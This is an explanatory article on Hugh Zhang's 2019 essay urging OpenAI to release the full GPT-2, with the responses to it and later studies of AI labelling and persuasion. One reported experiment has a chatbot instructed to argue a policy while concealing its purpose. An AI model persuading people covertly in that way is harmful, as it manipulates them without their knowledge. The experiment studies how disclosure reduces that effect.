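# Hugh Zhang's 2019 essay urging OpenAI to release the full GPT-2

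## What OpenAI announced and withheld in February 2019

On 14 February 2019, the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues a passage of text, in a blog post titled *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI released a small version of the program but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. On 19 February, Hugh Zhang responded with an essay, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang shared OpenAI's concern about misuse but argued that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and would harm research. He asked OpenAI to publish the full model, or at least to give a date for its release.

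Zhang was then a researcher in Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group and an editor of The Gradient, the online magazine that ran the essay. Students and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab founded the magazine in 2017, and its editorial board lists Zhang as a cofounder. The magazine also published an opposing reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who thanked Zhang, among others, for feedback on it.

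### What GPT-2 was

GPT-2 is a language model, which means that it computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. Radford, Wu and colleagues set out the design in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the technical paper that OpenAI published with the announcement. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on all the words before it:

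p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write with such a model, a program picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (The units are in fact words and pieces of words, 50,257 of them in GPT-2's vocabulary. The model can take account of at most 1,024 at a time, twice as many as its predecessor, GPT.)

The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training repeatedly runs the model over real text and shifts these numbers slightly, so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. The parameters' final values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and alter it. Without them, a person would have to repeat the training, which takes a great deal of text and computing power.

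The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality without reading them, Radford and colleagues took only those linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the points a post gets when other users like it. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it and the model would have seen the answers.

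OpenAI reported that the model, though trained only to predict the next word, could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree. It did these tasks much less well than specialised systems. Its best results were on prediction itself, which is usually measured by perplexity. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the typical (strictly, the geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the words that came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

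On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from at least 50 words or so of context, Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 8.6. The previous best was 99.8, and OpenAI put humans at about 1 to 2. The share of last words the model got exactly right improved much less, to 63% from an earlier best of 59%. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight prediction tests without training on those tests' own data. It did much worse than earlier models on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, probably because that test shuffles its sentences, which destroys the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using.

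GPT-2's text could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly, and sometimes described fires burning under water. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had picked the published samples by hand.

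Fine-tuning, which also matters for the dispute, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts to fit it to a style or task. This requires the model's weights. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which a user could ask for a review with a chosen star rating and product category. This ability is useful for a demonstration, but it is equally useful to someone who sells fake reviews.

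### What came out and what stayed back

On 14 February OpenAI published the technical paper, the weights of the smallest model, and the sampling code, which generates text from a trained model. It withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and the WebText dataset. Outsiders could therefore read how OpenAI had built GPT-2 and experiment with the smallest model, but they could not run the full model or retrain it from OpenAI's own materials. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, OpenAI had given a small number of journalists access to the full model before the announcement.

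Radford and colleagues had trained four models of the same design, and they reserved the name GPT-2 for the largest. Most later writers, including OpenAI's, use the name for the whole family. OpenAI first listed the two smaller models at 117 million and 345 million parameters, then corrected the counts to 124 million and 355 million. It explained in the notes accompanying the code that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". OpenAI also changed the counts for the two larger models slightly, as its follow-up post of August 2019 shows.

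| Parameters as first given | As later restated | Layers | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Weights on 14 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 35.1 | published |
| 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 15.6 | withheld |
| 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 10.9 | withheld |
| 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 48 | 8.6 | withheld |

In February, OpenAI released only the smallest GPT-2 model, which is the same size as the original GPT it had built the year before. It withheld even the second smallest, which is the same size as the largest version of BERT, a Google language model that anyone could already download. BERT was not built for writing long passages, so their equal size does not make the two models equally useful to a forger.

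Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model "unusual" the day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), because AI researchers were normally very open about sharing trained models. Zhang went further and wrote that no AI lab had ever refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. In this debate, "open source" meant publishing a model's code and weights for anyone to use. Usage has since become stricter. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) separates "open weights", where a developer publishes the weights, from "open source", which requires further freedoms under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Zhang mainly wanted OpenAI to release the full model, which meant publishing its weights.

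### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI named four things that people might do with a model like GPT-2:

- generate misleading news articles;
- impersonate others online;
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automate spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

It listed good uses alongside them, among them writing assistants, better dialogue systems and translation.

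People were already doing all four of these harmful things by hand before 2019. Language models were becoming easier to steer towards coherent, made-to-order text in any quantity, and OpenAI was concerned that, together with synthetic images, audio and video, they would make it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns. Groups with political aims were already using fake accounts and paid teams to harass people online, and OpenAI feared that they would use new tools in ways nobody had yet foreseen. OpenAI added that the public would have to become more sceptical of text on the internet. Zhang also relies on the public becoming more sceptical, but he concludes that OpenAI should release the full model.

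OpenAI argued only that these misuses were possible. It did not estimate how likely any of them was, or how much more harm the full model would do than the small one. It more or less conceded the point about likelihood when it released the full model that November. In the accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues recall that OpenAI had been unsure how best to characterise the risk of cheaper disinformation.

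In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI had written that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It now suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers have long debated how to publish work with clear potential for misuse, and argued that AI researchers would have to face the same question in some areas. The comparison supports having the debate but does not settle what to do with a text generator, because OpenAI did not adopt a particular rule from either field or argue that GPT-2 was as hazardous as a pathogen or a software exploit.

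OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them, so withholding the weights could not permanently prevent the release of a model like GPT-2. It hoped that fewer organisations would be able to release one at first, and that the AI community would have more time to discuss the consequences. It also urged governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, which would provide better evidence for later decisions about publication.

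The case for withholding depends on how long the delay would last and whether anyone would use the time well. OpenAI gave no estimate of its length. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI did not know before the announcement whether or how quickly other labs would build and publish similar systems. A delay of a few weeks would have achieved very little, but a year might have been useful.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. This promise did not commit OpenAI to any release, then or later.

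### Two errors in later accounts

The phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember as OpenAI's own description of GPT-2, comes from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's post. On the day of the announcement, the Guardian ran the headline "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". A day later, the Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which left out the "may be". When the full model came out in November, The Verge's headline described it as the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share". Zhang put the words in quotation marks and attributed them to media coverage.

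OpenAI withheld the model out of concern about misuse, and a reporter short of space could reasonably summarize that by calling the model dangerous. But that summary replaces a hedged precaution with a firm claim. Evidence that GPT-2 was fairly harmless would refute the claim, but it would not be enough to show that the precaution was wrong. A critic would have to show that OpenAI should have known in February that the model was fairly harmless, or that the harms of waiting outweighed the benefits.

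The other error concerns timing. Later writers often describe the February decision as the first step of a "staged release", in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and reviews the effects between steps. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, describes it this way. OpenAI did too by the end of 2019. Solaiman and colleagues write that it "adopted a 'staged release' process" instead of releasing the full model in February, and OpenAI's announcement of the full release refers to "our original staged release plan". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 decision and later led policy research at OpenAI, gave a similar account in 2025, recalling that OpenAI had released the model "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step" (Fortune, 2025).

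"Staged release" accurately describes what OpenAI did over 2019 as a whole, but OpenAI had not publicly announced such a plan in February. The term first appears in a May 2019 update, in which OpenAI wrote that it was now "implementing" staged release and published the second-smallest model. OpenAI added this update to the February post, so readers who open the page today can easily take the refusal and the plan for one statement.

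OpenAI may well have planned further releases from the start. An early version of the notes to its code contains the sentence "For now, we have only released a smaller (117M parameter) version". But as of 19 February, OpenAI had given readers no schedule, no list of intermediate models and no conditions for releasing more, so Zhang was responding to an indefinite refusal. He accepted that a small delay between a paper and its code might be wise for some results. If OpenAI believed that GPT-2 was one of them, he wanted it to commit to releasing the model "by a specific date in the near future".

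## Zhang's argument that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety

Zhang thought that publishing the full model would protect the public better than withholding it. His reasoning in The Gradient comes down to four claims:

1. Technologies with potential for dangerous misuse are either destructive or deceptive.
2. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do.
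3. GPT-2 is a deceptive technology.
4. Publishing a model spreads that knowledge further than announcing a research result does.

If all of these hold, OpenAI's refusal left people less prepared for machine-written text than a release would have. The argument also assumes, though Zhang did not say so, that the added awareness would prevent more harm than the added access to the model would cause. He argued separately that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to anyone malicious. If that is right, the added access would do little harm, and the added awareness would not have to prevent much to outweigh it.

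### Destructive and deceptive technologies

Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, which do damage in the physical world, from deceptive ones, which work on people's minds. He listed chemical weapons, engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and the atom bomb as destructive. His examples of deceptive technologies ranged from the printing press to deepfakes, in which software puts one person's facial expressions onto another. He thought that most fears about AI misuse, apart from autonomous weapons, concerned deception.

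Zhang wanted society to treat nuclear weapons and forgeries in opposite ways. A nuclear weapon kills people whatever they know about it, so governments have to restrict both the uranium and the instructions. "Bullets do not discriminate on one's beliefs," he wrote. But he thought that a researcher's silence achieved little by itself even for weapons, because others would rediscover the result within months or years unless some outside force stopped them. A faked recording of Barack Obama speaking Chinese fools only people who don't know that software can imitate a voice, so Zhang thought the best protection against forgery was to tell everybody how good the forgeries had become.

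### Harm by volume

This classification fits a single doctored photograph better than a machine that can write without limit. Zelikman's reply in The Gradient, on which Zhang gave feedback, is mainly about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support for a cause. Companies and governments already did this, but they had to either pay people to write varied messages, which was slow and expensive, or post the same message many times, which was easy to spot. The fake comments supporting the US Federal Communications Commission's decision against net neutrality were recognisable because their format was almost identical. Zelikman argued that GPT-2 would let anyone produce any number of short, varied comments on any article.

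Awareness only partly protects readers against astroturfing. A reader may know that some of the comments under an article are fake, but not which ones, or how many real people hold the view. The sensible response is to stop treating comments as evidence of public opinion, which defeats the astroturfer but also means that nobody listens to the real commenters.

Flooding a forum does damage even when it deceives nobody. Zelikman pointed out that users cannot simply ignore bots that hold most of the accounts and write like everyone else. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how software maintainers have since experienced some of this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, recalled months of AI-generated security reports that were obviously wrong: "It was kind of funny. It didn't really worry us." His experience supports Zhang, since reports that the developers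 recognised as junk did little harm. But by the spring of 2026 the reports had improved, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on reports that he had to read even though he knew they came from AI.

Spam and phishing are a mixed case. A phishing message has to deceive someone, but the sender needs only a few victims. If publicity cuts the share of people who fall for a message from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a sender who can now write and send ten times as many messages for the same money still finds as many victims. Whether awareness keeps the number of victims from rising depends on how much it lowers the success rate and how much the model lowers the cost per message, and Zhang estimated neither.

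GPT-2 was thus a deceptive technology in only some of its uses. Zhang's two categories leave out harm that is neither physical nor dependent on what people believe.

### Awareness as a defence

Zhang's main evidence that public awareness limits the harm from fakes is the history of photo editing. Joseph Stalin had his executed enemies removed from official photographs, and his propagandists changed the writing on protesters' signs into revolutionary slogans. According to Zhang, this worked because few people then knew that anyone could alter a photograph. By his account, a high-school student can now use Photoshop, everybody knows it, and the fakes amount to pranks and short-lived publicity stunts. He expected the same of generated voices, images and text, writing that "society will simply learn to become more skeptical."

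The Stalin half of the comparison is weak. Zhang credits the doctored pictures with letting Stalin imprison and execute millions without losing power, but Stalin also had a secret police and control of the press. A Soviet citizen who recognized a picture as fake could not safely say so. The Photoshop half is better evidence because it shows a society coping with nearly universal access to a tool for forgery, but it doesn't establish that people coped because they knew pictures could be faked. For most of Photoshop's thirty years, each convincing fake also took skill and time.

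Zelikman agreed that awareness of a technology is "crucial" to countering it, but he objected that distrust of text would do more harm than distrust of photographs. On social media, he argued, pictures usually reinforce a claim that somebody has made in words. If readers became as wary of the words, they would need another way to decide whom to believe, and Zelikman disliked all the options. Sites could verify every user's identity (Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users at the time), but this would end anonymity, and even if verified accounts could stay anonymous, people could sell theirs. Readers could choose to trust only people they already knew, but this would formalise echo chambers and make open forums pointless. People could also write at greater length, but this would help only until the models could do the same.

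Researchers have since tested whether people resist a text once they know that a machine wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made almost no difference to their support. The estimated gap between messages labelled as AI-written and unlabelled messages was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 2.0.

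That result weakens Zhang's claim, though the test was narrow. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, corrected the factual errors in the messages, and described the AI as an expert, which may have made people trust it more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a slightly different result, with labels making people rate a text as less accurate but having no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy it described.

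A more recent experiment separates knowing that a message is AI-generated from knowing what the AI was instructed to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would take and the order to conceal its purpose.

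| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone had no measurable effect, perhaps because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect. This is the best support for Zhang in these studies, since he wanted people to know about "the potential for manipulation" and not merely that machines can write. But half of the effect remained, under conditions far more favourable than he could have expected in practice, because participants read the chatbot's exact instructions just before the conversation, whereas Zhang was counting on a general awareness that such programs exist. Rauchfleisch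 and Jungherr also warn that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to seeing them.

Both experiments tested persuasion by argument, which differs from the forgery in Zhang's examples. A doctored photograph works only if the viewer believes it shows a real event. An argument can be just as convincing when the reader knows a machine wrote it, because it persuades through reasons and evidence. Zhang's claim is therefore most plausible for impersonation and faked testimony, where the victim must be wrong about who is speaking, and much less plausible for propaganda that consists of persuasive reasoning.

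Greater scepticism also does harm when people apply it to true reports. *Echoes of Doubt* describes an experiment in which 897 Canadian adults watched explainer videos on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Afterwards, the viewers were more likely to call online news false but no better at telling false news from true. Zhang's example of Putin on a bear doesn't show this problem, because a genuine photograph of that scene is unlikely to turn up and be wrongly dismissed.

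Labels can have the same side effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people trusted headlines less when they had an AI label, even if the headlines were true, because people assumed a machine had written the whole text.

A field experiment by the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung had a more encouraging result. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports that the newspaper showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and after five months slightly more of them were still subscribers. People who learn that fakes are common may turn to a source with a reputation to protect. Zhang could fairly count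 that as adaptation, but it helps established newspapers more than it helps an unknown person posting on Reddit.

### Publicity without release

Zhang anticipated the objection that OpenAI could warn the public without publishing the model. He answered that only keen machine-learning practitioners read OpenAI's research blog, while the things people build from open-source work reach a much wider audience. He cited the website thispersondoesnotexist.com, which displays computer-generated portraits of nonexistent people and had reached the top of Product Hunt, where users vote for new products. He also cited a portrait that artists had made with open-source AI, which sold at a major auction in 2018 for nearly half a million dollars.

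Both cases show that an open model can bring a technology to public attention, but they don't show that the public needs the weights. Visitors to a website can see what a model does without having a copy of it. OpenAI could have run a public demonstration of the full GPT-2, limited how much text each visitor could generate, and gained much of the same publicity.

GPT-2 is also an awkward example for Zhang, because the refusal to release it made news. He noted "a flurry of media coverage" in The Gradient, and general newspapers such as the Guardian had carried the story. Another language model released in the usual way might well have received less attention. His view still has some merit, because people who use a model learn what its mistakes look like, while a headline about a program too dangerous to release may only lead them to overestimate it.

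Zelikman thought withholding GPT-2 drew attention because it was dramatic. He would have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. He did not, so he preferred an outright refusal, which he expected to put more pressure on them. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay with a set release date, so the two were closer on this point than the titles of their essays suggest.

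### How capable GPT-2 was

Zhang also argued, independently of his distinction between destruction and deception, that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to misuse. His evidence was OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns. OpenAI had given the model an opening in which a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. The model's continuation names the animals after their "distinctive horn" and in the next sentence calls them "four-horned". It then dates the mystery back almost two centuries, although the opening presents the discovery as new.

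Zhang took these contradictions as evidence that GPT-2 did not understand what it was writing. He added that OpenAI had picked both the opening and the output. In a story about talking unicorns, sentences that would be nonsense elsewhere can pass as fantasy. Programs with fixed grammatical rules had long produced postmodernist essays and mathematical papers that look right at a glance but mean nothing, and he considered coherence the difficult part. He concluded that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

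He also doubted that GPT-2 was better than models anyone could already download. Google's researchers had shown that BERT gained from reading the words on both sides of a gap, whatever the model's size, while GPT-2 reads only the words before it. OpenAI had published no such comparison, and it had not fine-tuned GPT-2 for tasks such as summarising, which would have let others compare it with BERT. This is a reasonable complaint about the research, but it has little bearing on misuse, since BERT was of little use to a forger.

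A correction at the end of the essay weakens the argument further. Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, had told Zhang that the essay linked to the wrong page of raw samples. Zhang acknowledged that the right ones were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories" and revised the text. In the published version he still finds similar flaws in the raw output, but he also calls GPT-2's writing "a cut above" that of any other generative language model he had seen. The correction implies that OpenAI's selection of samples had not made the model look much better than it was. The need to select good samples would also do little to prevent misuse, because a propagandist can generate several versions and keep the best.

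Zelikman replied that fake news had never needed coherence. Roughly 23% of Americans admitted to having shared fake news, and in his view a false story only had to roughly match its headline. A reader who shares an article after seeing the headline will not notice inconsistencies in details such as how many horns the unicorns have. Astroturfing requires the model to stay consistent for only a sentence or two.

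Zhang also cited test results to show that GPT-2 was a real advance in using long stretches of context. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 8.6, against an earlier 99. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 17.48, against 18.3 for Transformer-XL, which had been trained on that collection. GPT-2 had not been, though Zelikman noted that a few per cent of the test material overlapped with its training data. Zhang accepted the common criticism that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, and replied that this made further improvement likely.

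The LAMBADA perplexities make the advance look larger than it was, since GPT-2's accuracy on the same test was only slightly better than the earlier best. Perplexity also does not measure how many people a model's text fools, which researchers at Cornell tested directly on readers later in 2019. Zelikman's figures show that GPT-2 was something new, but not whether it was dangerous.

If Zhang was right that GPT-2 was too weak to misuse, that was a good reason to release it, but not to release a successor that wrote better. To justify releasing such a successor, he would have had to rely solely on his argument about awareness.

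### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system just by connecting to it. Such an attack works whatever the victim believes, so Zhang's case for releasing GPT-2 does not apply here. The model's abilities were real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it found the gain in discovering them unclear. Some critics saw the restriction as marketing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based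 marketing to promote Mythos*. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described a routine of "Scare, hype, release" going back to GPT-2. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that pass requests about hacking and certain other subjects to a weaker model.

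## Zhang's argument that withholding would harm research, and how others reacted

Zhang argued in The Gradient that withholding GPT-2 would harm AI research considerably by slowing researchers down, making results harder to check, and encouraging other laboratories to stop sharing their work. Without these harms, a slight suspicion of danger would have been enough reason to withhold it.

### Speed, checking and precedent

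Zhang credited much of AI's recent growth to researchers sharing their code and weights, which lets others build on the work straight away instead of recreating it. By his account, anyone with an internet connection could read the same research as a Stanford professor, copy the code, and rent a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip researchers use to train models, for a few cents an hour. Google's BERT, a model shared this way, had been public for less than half a year when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) credited it with "massive waves" of later research. Most of that research started from BERT's weights, which would have been expensive to recreate.

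However, OpenAI had held back only part of one project. Researchers still had BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a paper describing the method, so withholding the full model mainly hurt work that needed it, such as studying its errors or learning to detect its output. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said the decision harmed students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious users from copying the model. Even Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who defended the decision, was sad about the "tinkerers" who could have built applications on GPT-2.

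Zhang was more concerned about checking results across the field than about checking GPT-2's. He expected nobody to doubt OpenAI's results, because OpenAI had earned its reputation by publishing earlier work openly. But he warned that other laboratories would lie, and that without code nobody could catch them. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, thought OpenAI had met the usual standard for papers in the field. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he pointed out that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each showcased text had taken. He still wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried.

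To test whether GPT-2 was merely repeating its training data, OpenAI measured how much the model's samples overlapped with that data, and found less overlap than in human-written text set aside for testing. Lowe found this fairly convincing, but outsiders could not repeat the measurement because OpenAI had withheld the training data, WebText. Zhang asked mainly for the model, and its weights alone would not have allowed them to repeat it.

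Zhang worried most that OpenAI would set a precedent. It was one of the most influential organisations in AI, and if it stopped sharing, others might follow. EFF explained that companies already have reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and that they publish largely because researchers expect everyone to. If a respected laboratory breaks with that expectation and suffers little for it, secrecy becomes easier for the rest. EFF feared "an arms race between corporate giants".

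### A delay with a date

Zhang was willing to accept a short delay with a fixed release date for especially dangerous deceptive technologies. Without the delay, a malicious actor who moved quickly could use the new tool before the public had absorbed the news.

Setting a release date would have removed much of the harm Zhang feared from the precedent, since laboratories that followed OpenAI's example would be delaying release rather than refusing it. It would also have let researchers plan. But a developer has to choose the date before knowing what people will do with the model. Zhang did not say how long the delay should be, or whether OpenAI could extend it if serious misuse appeared in the meantime.

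### "Science as usual"

Many academics saw little reason to debate a delay because they thought the model was nothing special. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, made this case in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He called GPT-2 good work but "science-as-usual", the sort of advance he would expect within a month or two from any of dozens of equally strong groups. He argued that withholding it made sense only if OpenAI had something the others lacked. Still, he had considered the danger real since 2015, when he trained networks to write fake product reviews.

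If Zhang was right that others could easily build the model, withholding it would do little for safety, but it would also do little damage to research by groups that could afford to train their own. His complaint about speed therefore applies mostly to people who couldn't afford to, which was Anandkumar's point.

Other critics in the field accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the partial release a publicity stunt, and Anandkumar said OpenAI was using danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* quotes the joke and a more substantial complaint from the researcher Matt Gardner. He knew of no outside researchers who had seen the large model,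 although journalists had. OpenAI had briefed selected reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so their stories appeared together.

An embargo is ordinary practice and doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the model to get coverage. Lipton thought that OpenAI might be genuinely concerned, but that it also had a history of using its blog to win outsize attention for immature work. Lowe, who knew some of the people involved, believed they cared about the consequences but admitted that outsiders couldn't be sure. He was more troubled by the sarcasm of famous researchers, which he thought taught newcomers to dismiss the social effects of their work. He suggested a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors to complete before releasing anything.

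### EFF's criticism

EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised how OpenAI had handled the decision. It said OpenAI had listed general risks without anything resembling a rigorous assessment, and had prevented researchers from doing one by keeping the model from them. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before making such a decision again.

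EFF also disputed OpenAI's description of the partial release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. EFF objected that OpenAI had given no date for publication and that no company could repair society's vulnerability to fake text. It concluded that delaying publication would not reduce the danger, which would only grow as powerful institutions reproduced the model.

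That conclusion goes too far. Social media companies could use a few months to improve their detection of fake accounts, though they could not fix the problem completely. But EFF was right that waiting helps only if someone uses the time, and OpenAI had told the public little about how it should be used.

### Zelikman's proposals

Eric Zelikman defended the refusal but tried to reduce its drawbacks. He proposed in The Gradient that OpenAI give the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, for well-defined research. This would let selected outsiders check the results, but it would not help Cammarata's tinkerers. It would also depend on every recipient keeping the files safe. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judged such limits unreliable for downloadable models, since a developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients share the models with others.

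Zelikman accepted that large companies and governments, which had the most to gain from fake text, could build their own version, and he expected one to be online within months. He therefore looked to the law to do what secrecy could not. He wanted:

- international agreements limiting how companies and governments use AI to influence the public;
- formal accountability for companies that cause harm by releasing or using AI negligently or maliciously;
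- a debate on whether to separate the models that technology companies may build for research from those they may build for sale.

He also suggested that institutional review boards, the committees that protect human subjects in experiments, might take on some responsibility for misuse. He left the details open and admitted that governments would struggle to enforce rules on companies abroad. If new laws took longer than the few months he expected a replication to take, withholding the full GPT-2 would stop being effective before they were in place.

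### Jeremy Howard's estimate

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai tried to estimate the cost of replicating GPT-2. He wrote his post partly because Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, had asked whether anyone had seen a compelling case against the decision to withhold the model. He tried to make that case, though he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

Howard first answered the academics who saw nothing new in GPT-2. He agreed that it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but he thought the hard part of technology is usually showing that something can be done. He had warned about the misuse of language models for some time, but people outside the field paid attention only when OpenAI showed them the results.

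His cost estimate starts from the original GPT, which took 8 GPUs a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Howard guessed that OpenAI had become faster at training but that the new model needed more passes over its data, and he let the two cancel out. That left 80 GPUs for a month, or ten servers with 8 GPUs each. Amazon rented out such a server for $7.34 an hour:

$7.34 × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ $5,300 per server

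$5,300 × 10 servers ≈ $53,000

Howard rounded this to $50,000 and doubled it to allow for trial and error. A group willing to train for ten months could instead buy 8 GPUs and a machine to hold them for around $20,000.

Howard presented the figures as a rough guess. He also wrote that OpenAI had made its code available, but it had withheld the training code, so a group copying GPT-2 would have had to write that code and collect the web pages itself. Still, he concluded that $100,000 would stop a student or a small company but not a government trying to swing a foreign election, and that would hold even if his estimate were wrong by a factor of several. He thought such governments were the most likely to seriously misuse the model.

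He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, and he counted this in favour of withholding because it would give people time to prepare. He compared a release without warning to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, which exploits a flaw before defenders can fix it, and he was reluctant to make such releases normal in AI.

Zhang thought the only practical defence against disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and counter it. Many people working together would do this better than a few, as they had with Wikipedia and open-source software, but most of them did not have the $100,000 needed to replicate GPT-2. Without the model, they would also have little idea of what it could and could not do. Withholding it might therefore keep it from more defenders than attackers.

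Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard answered, "Frankly, I don't know." Releasing it would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding it would leave people with weaker defences and less understanding. His post supports Zhang's view of who secrecy would harm, but it also makes the best case for the short delay Zhang was willing to accept.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Zhang ended his essay with the hope that 2019 would not be the "inflection point" at which machine learning turned from an open field into a closed one. OpenAI's own main language models did more or less become closed after that year. The company published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, but not the weights of its successor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' programs send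 text to OpenAI's computers and receive the continuation without access to the weights.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its model through an API instead of releasing it for download. Sales would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API. It contrasted this with GPT-2, saying that misuse is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. It said it would end access for spam, harassment and astroturfing, all of which people had worried about in 2019.

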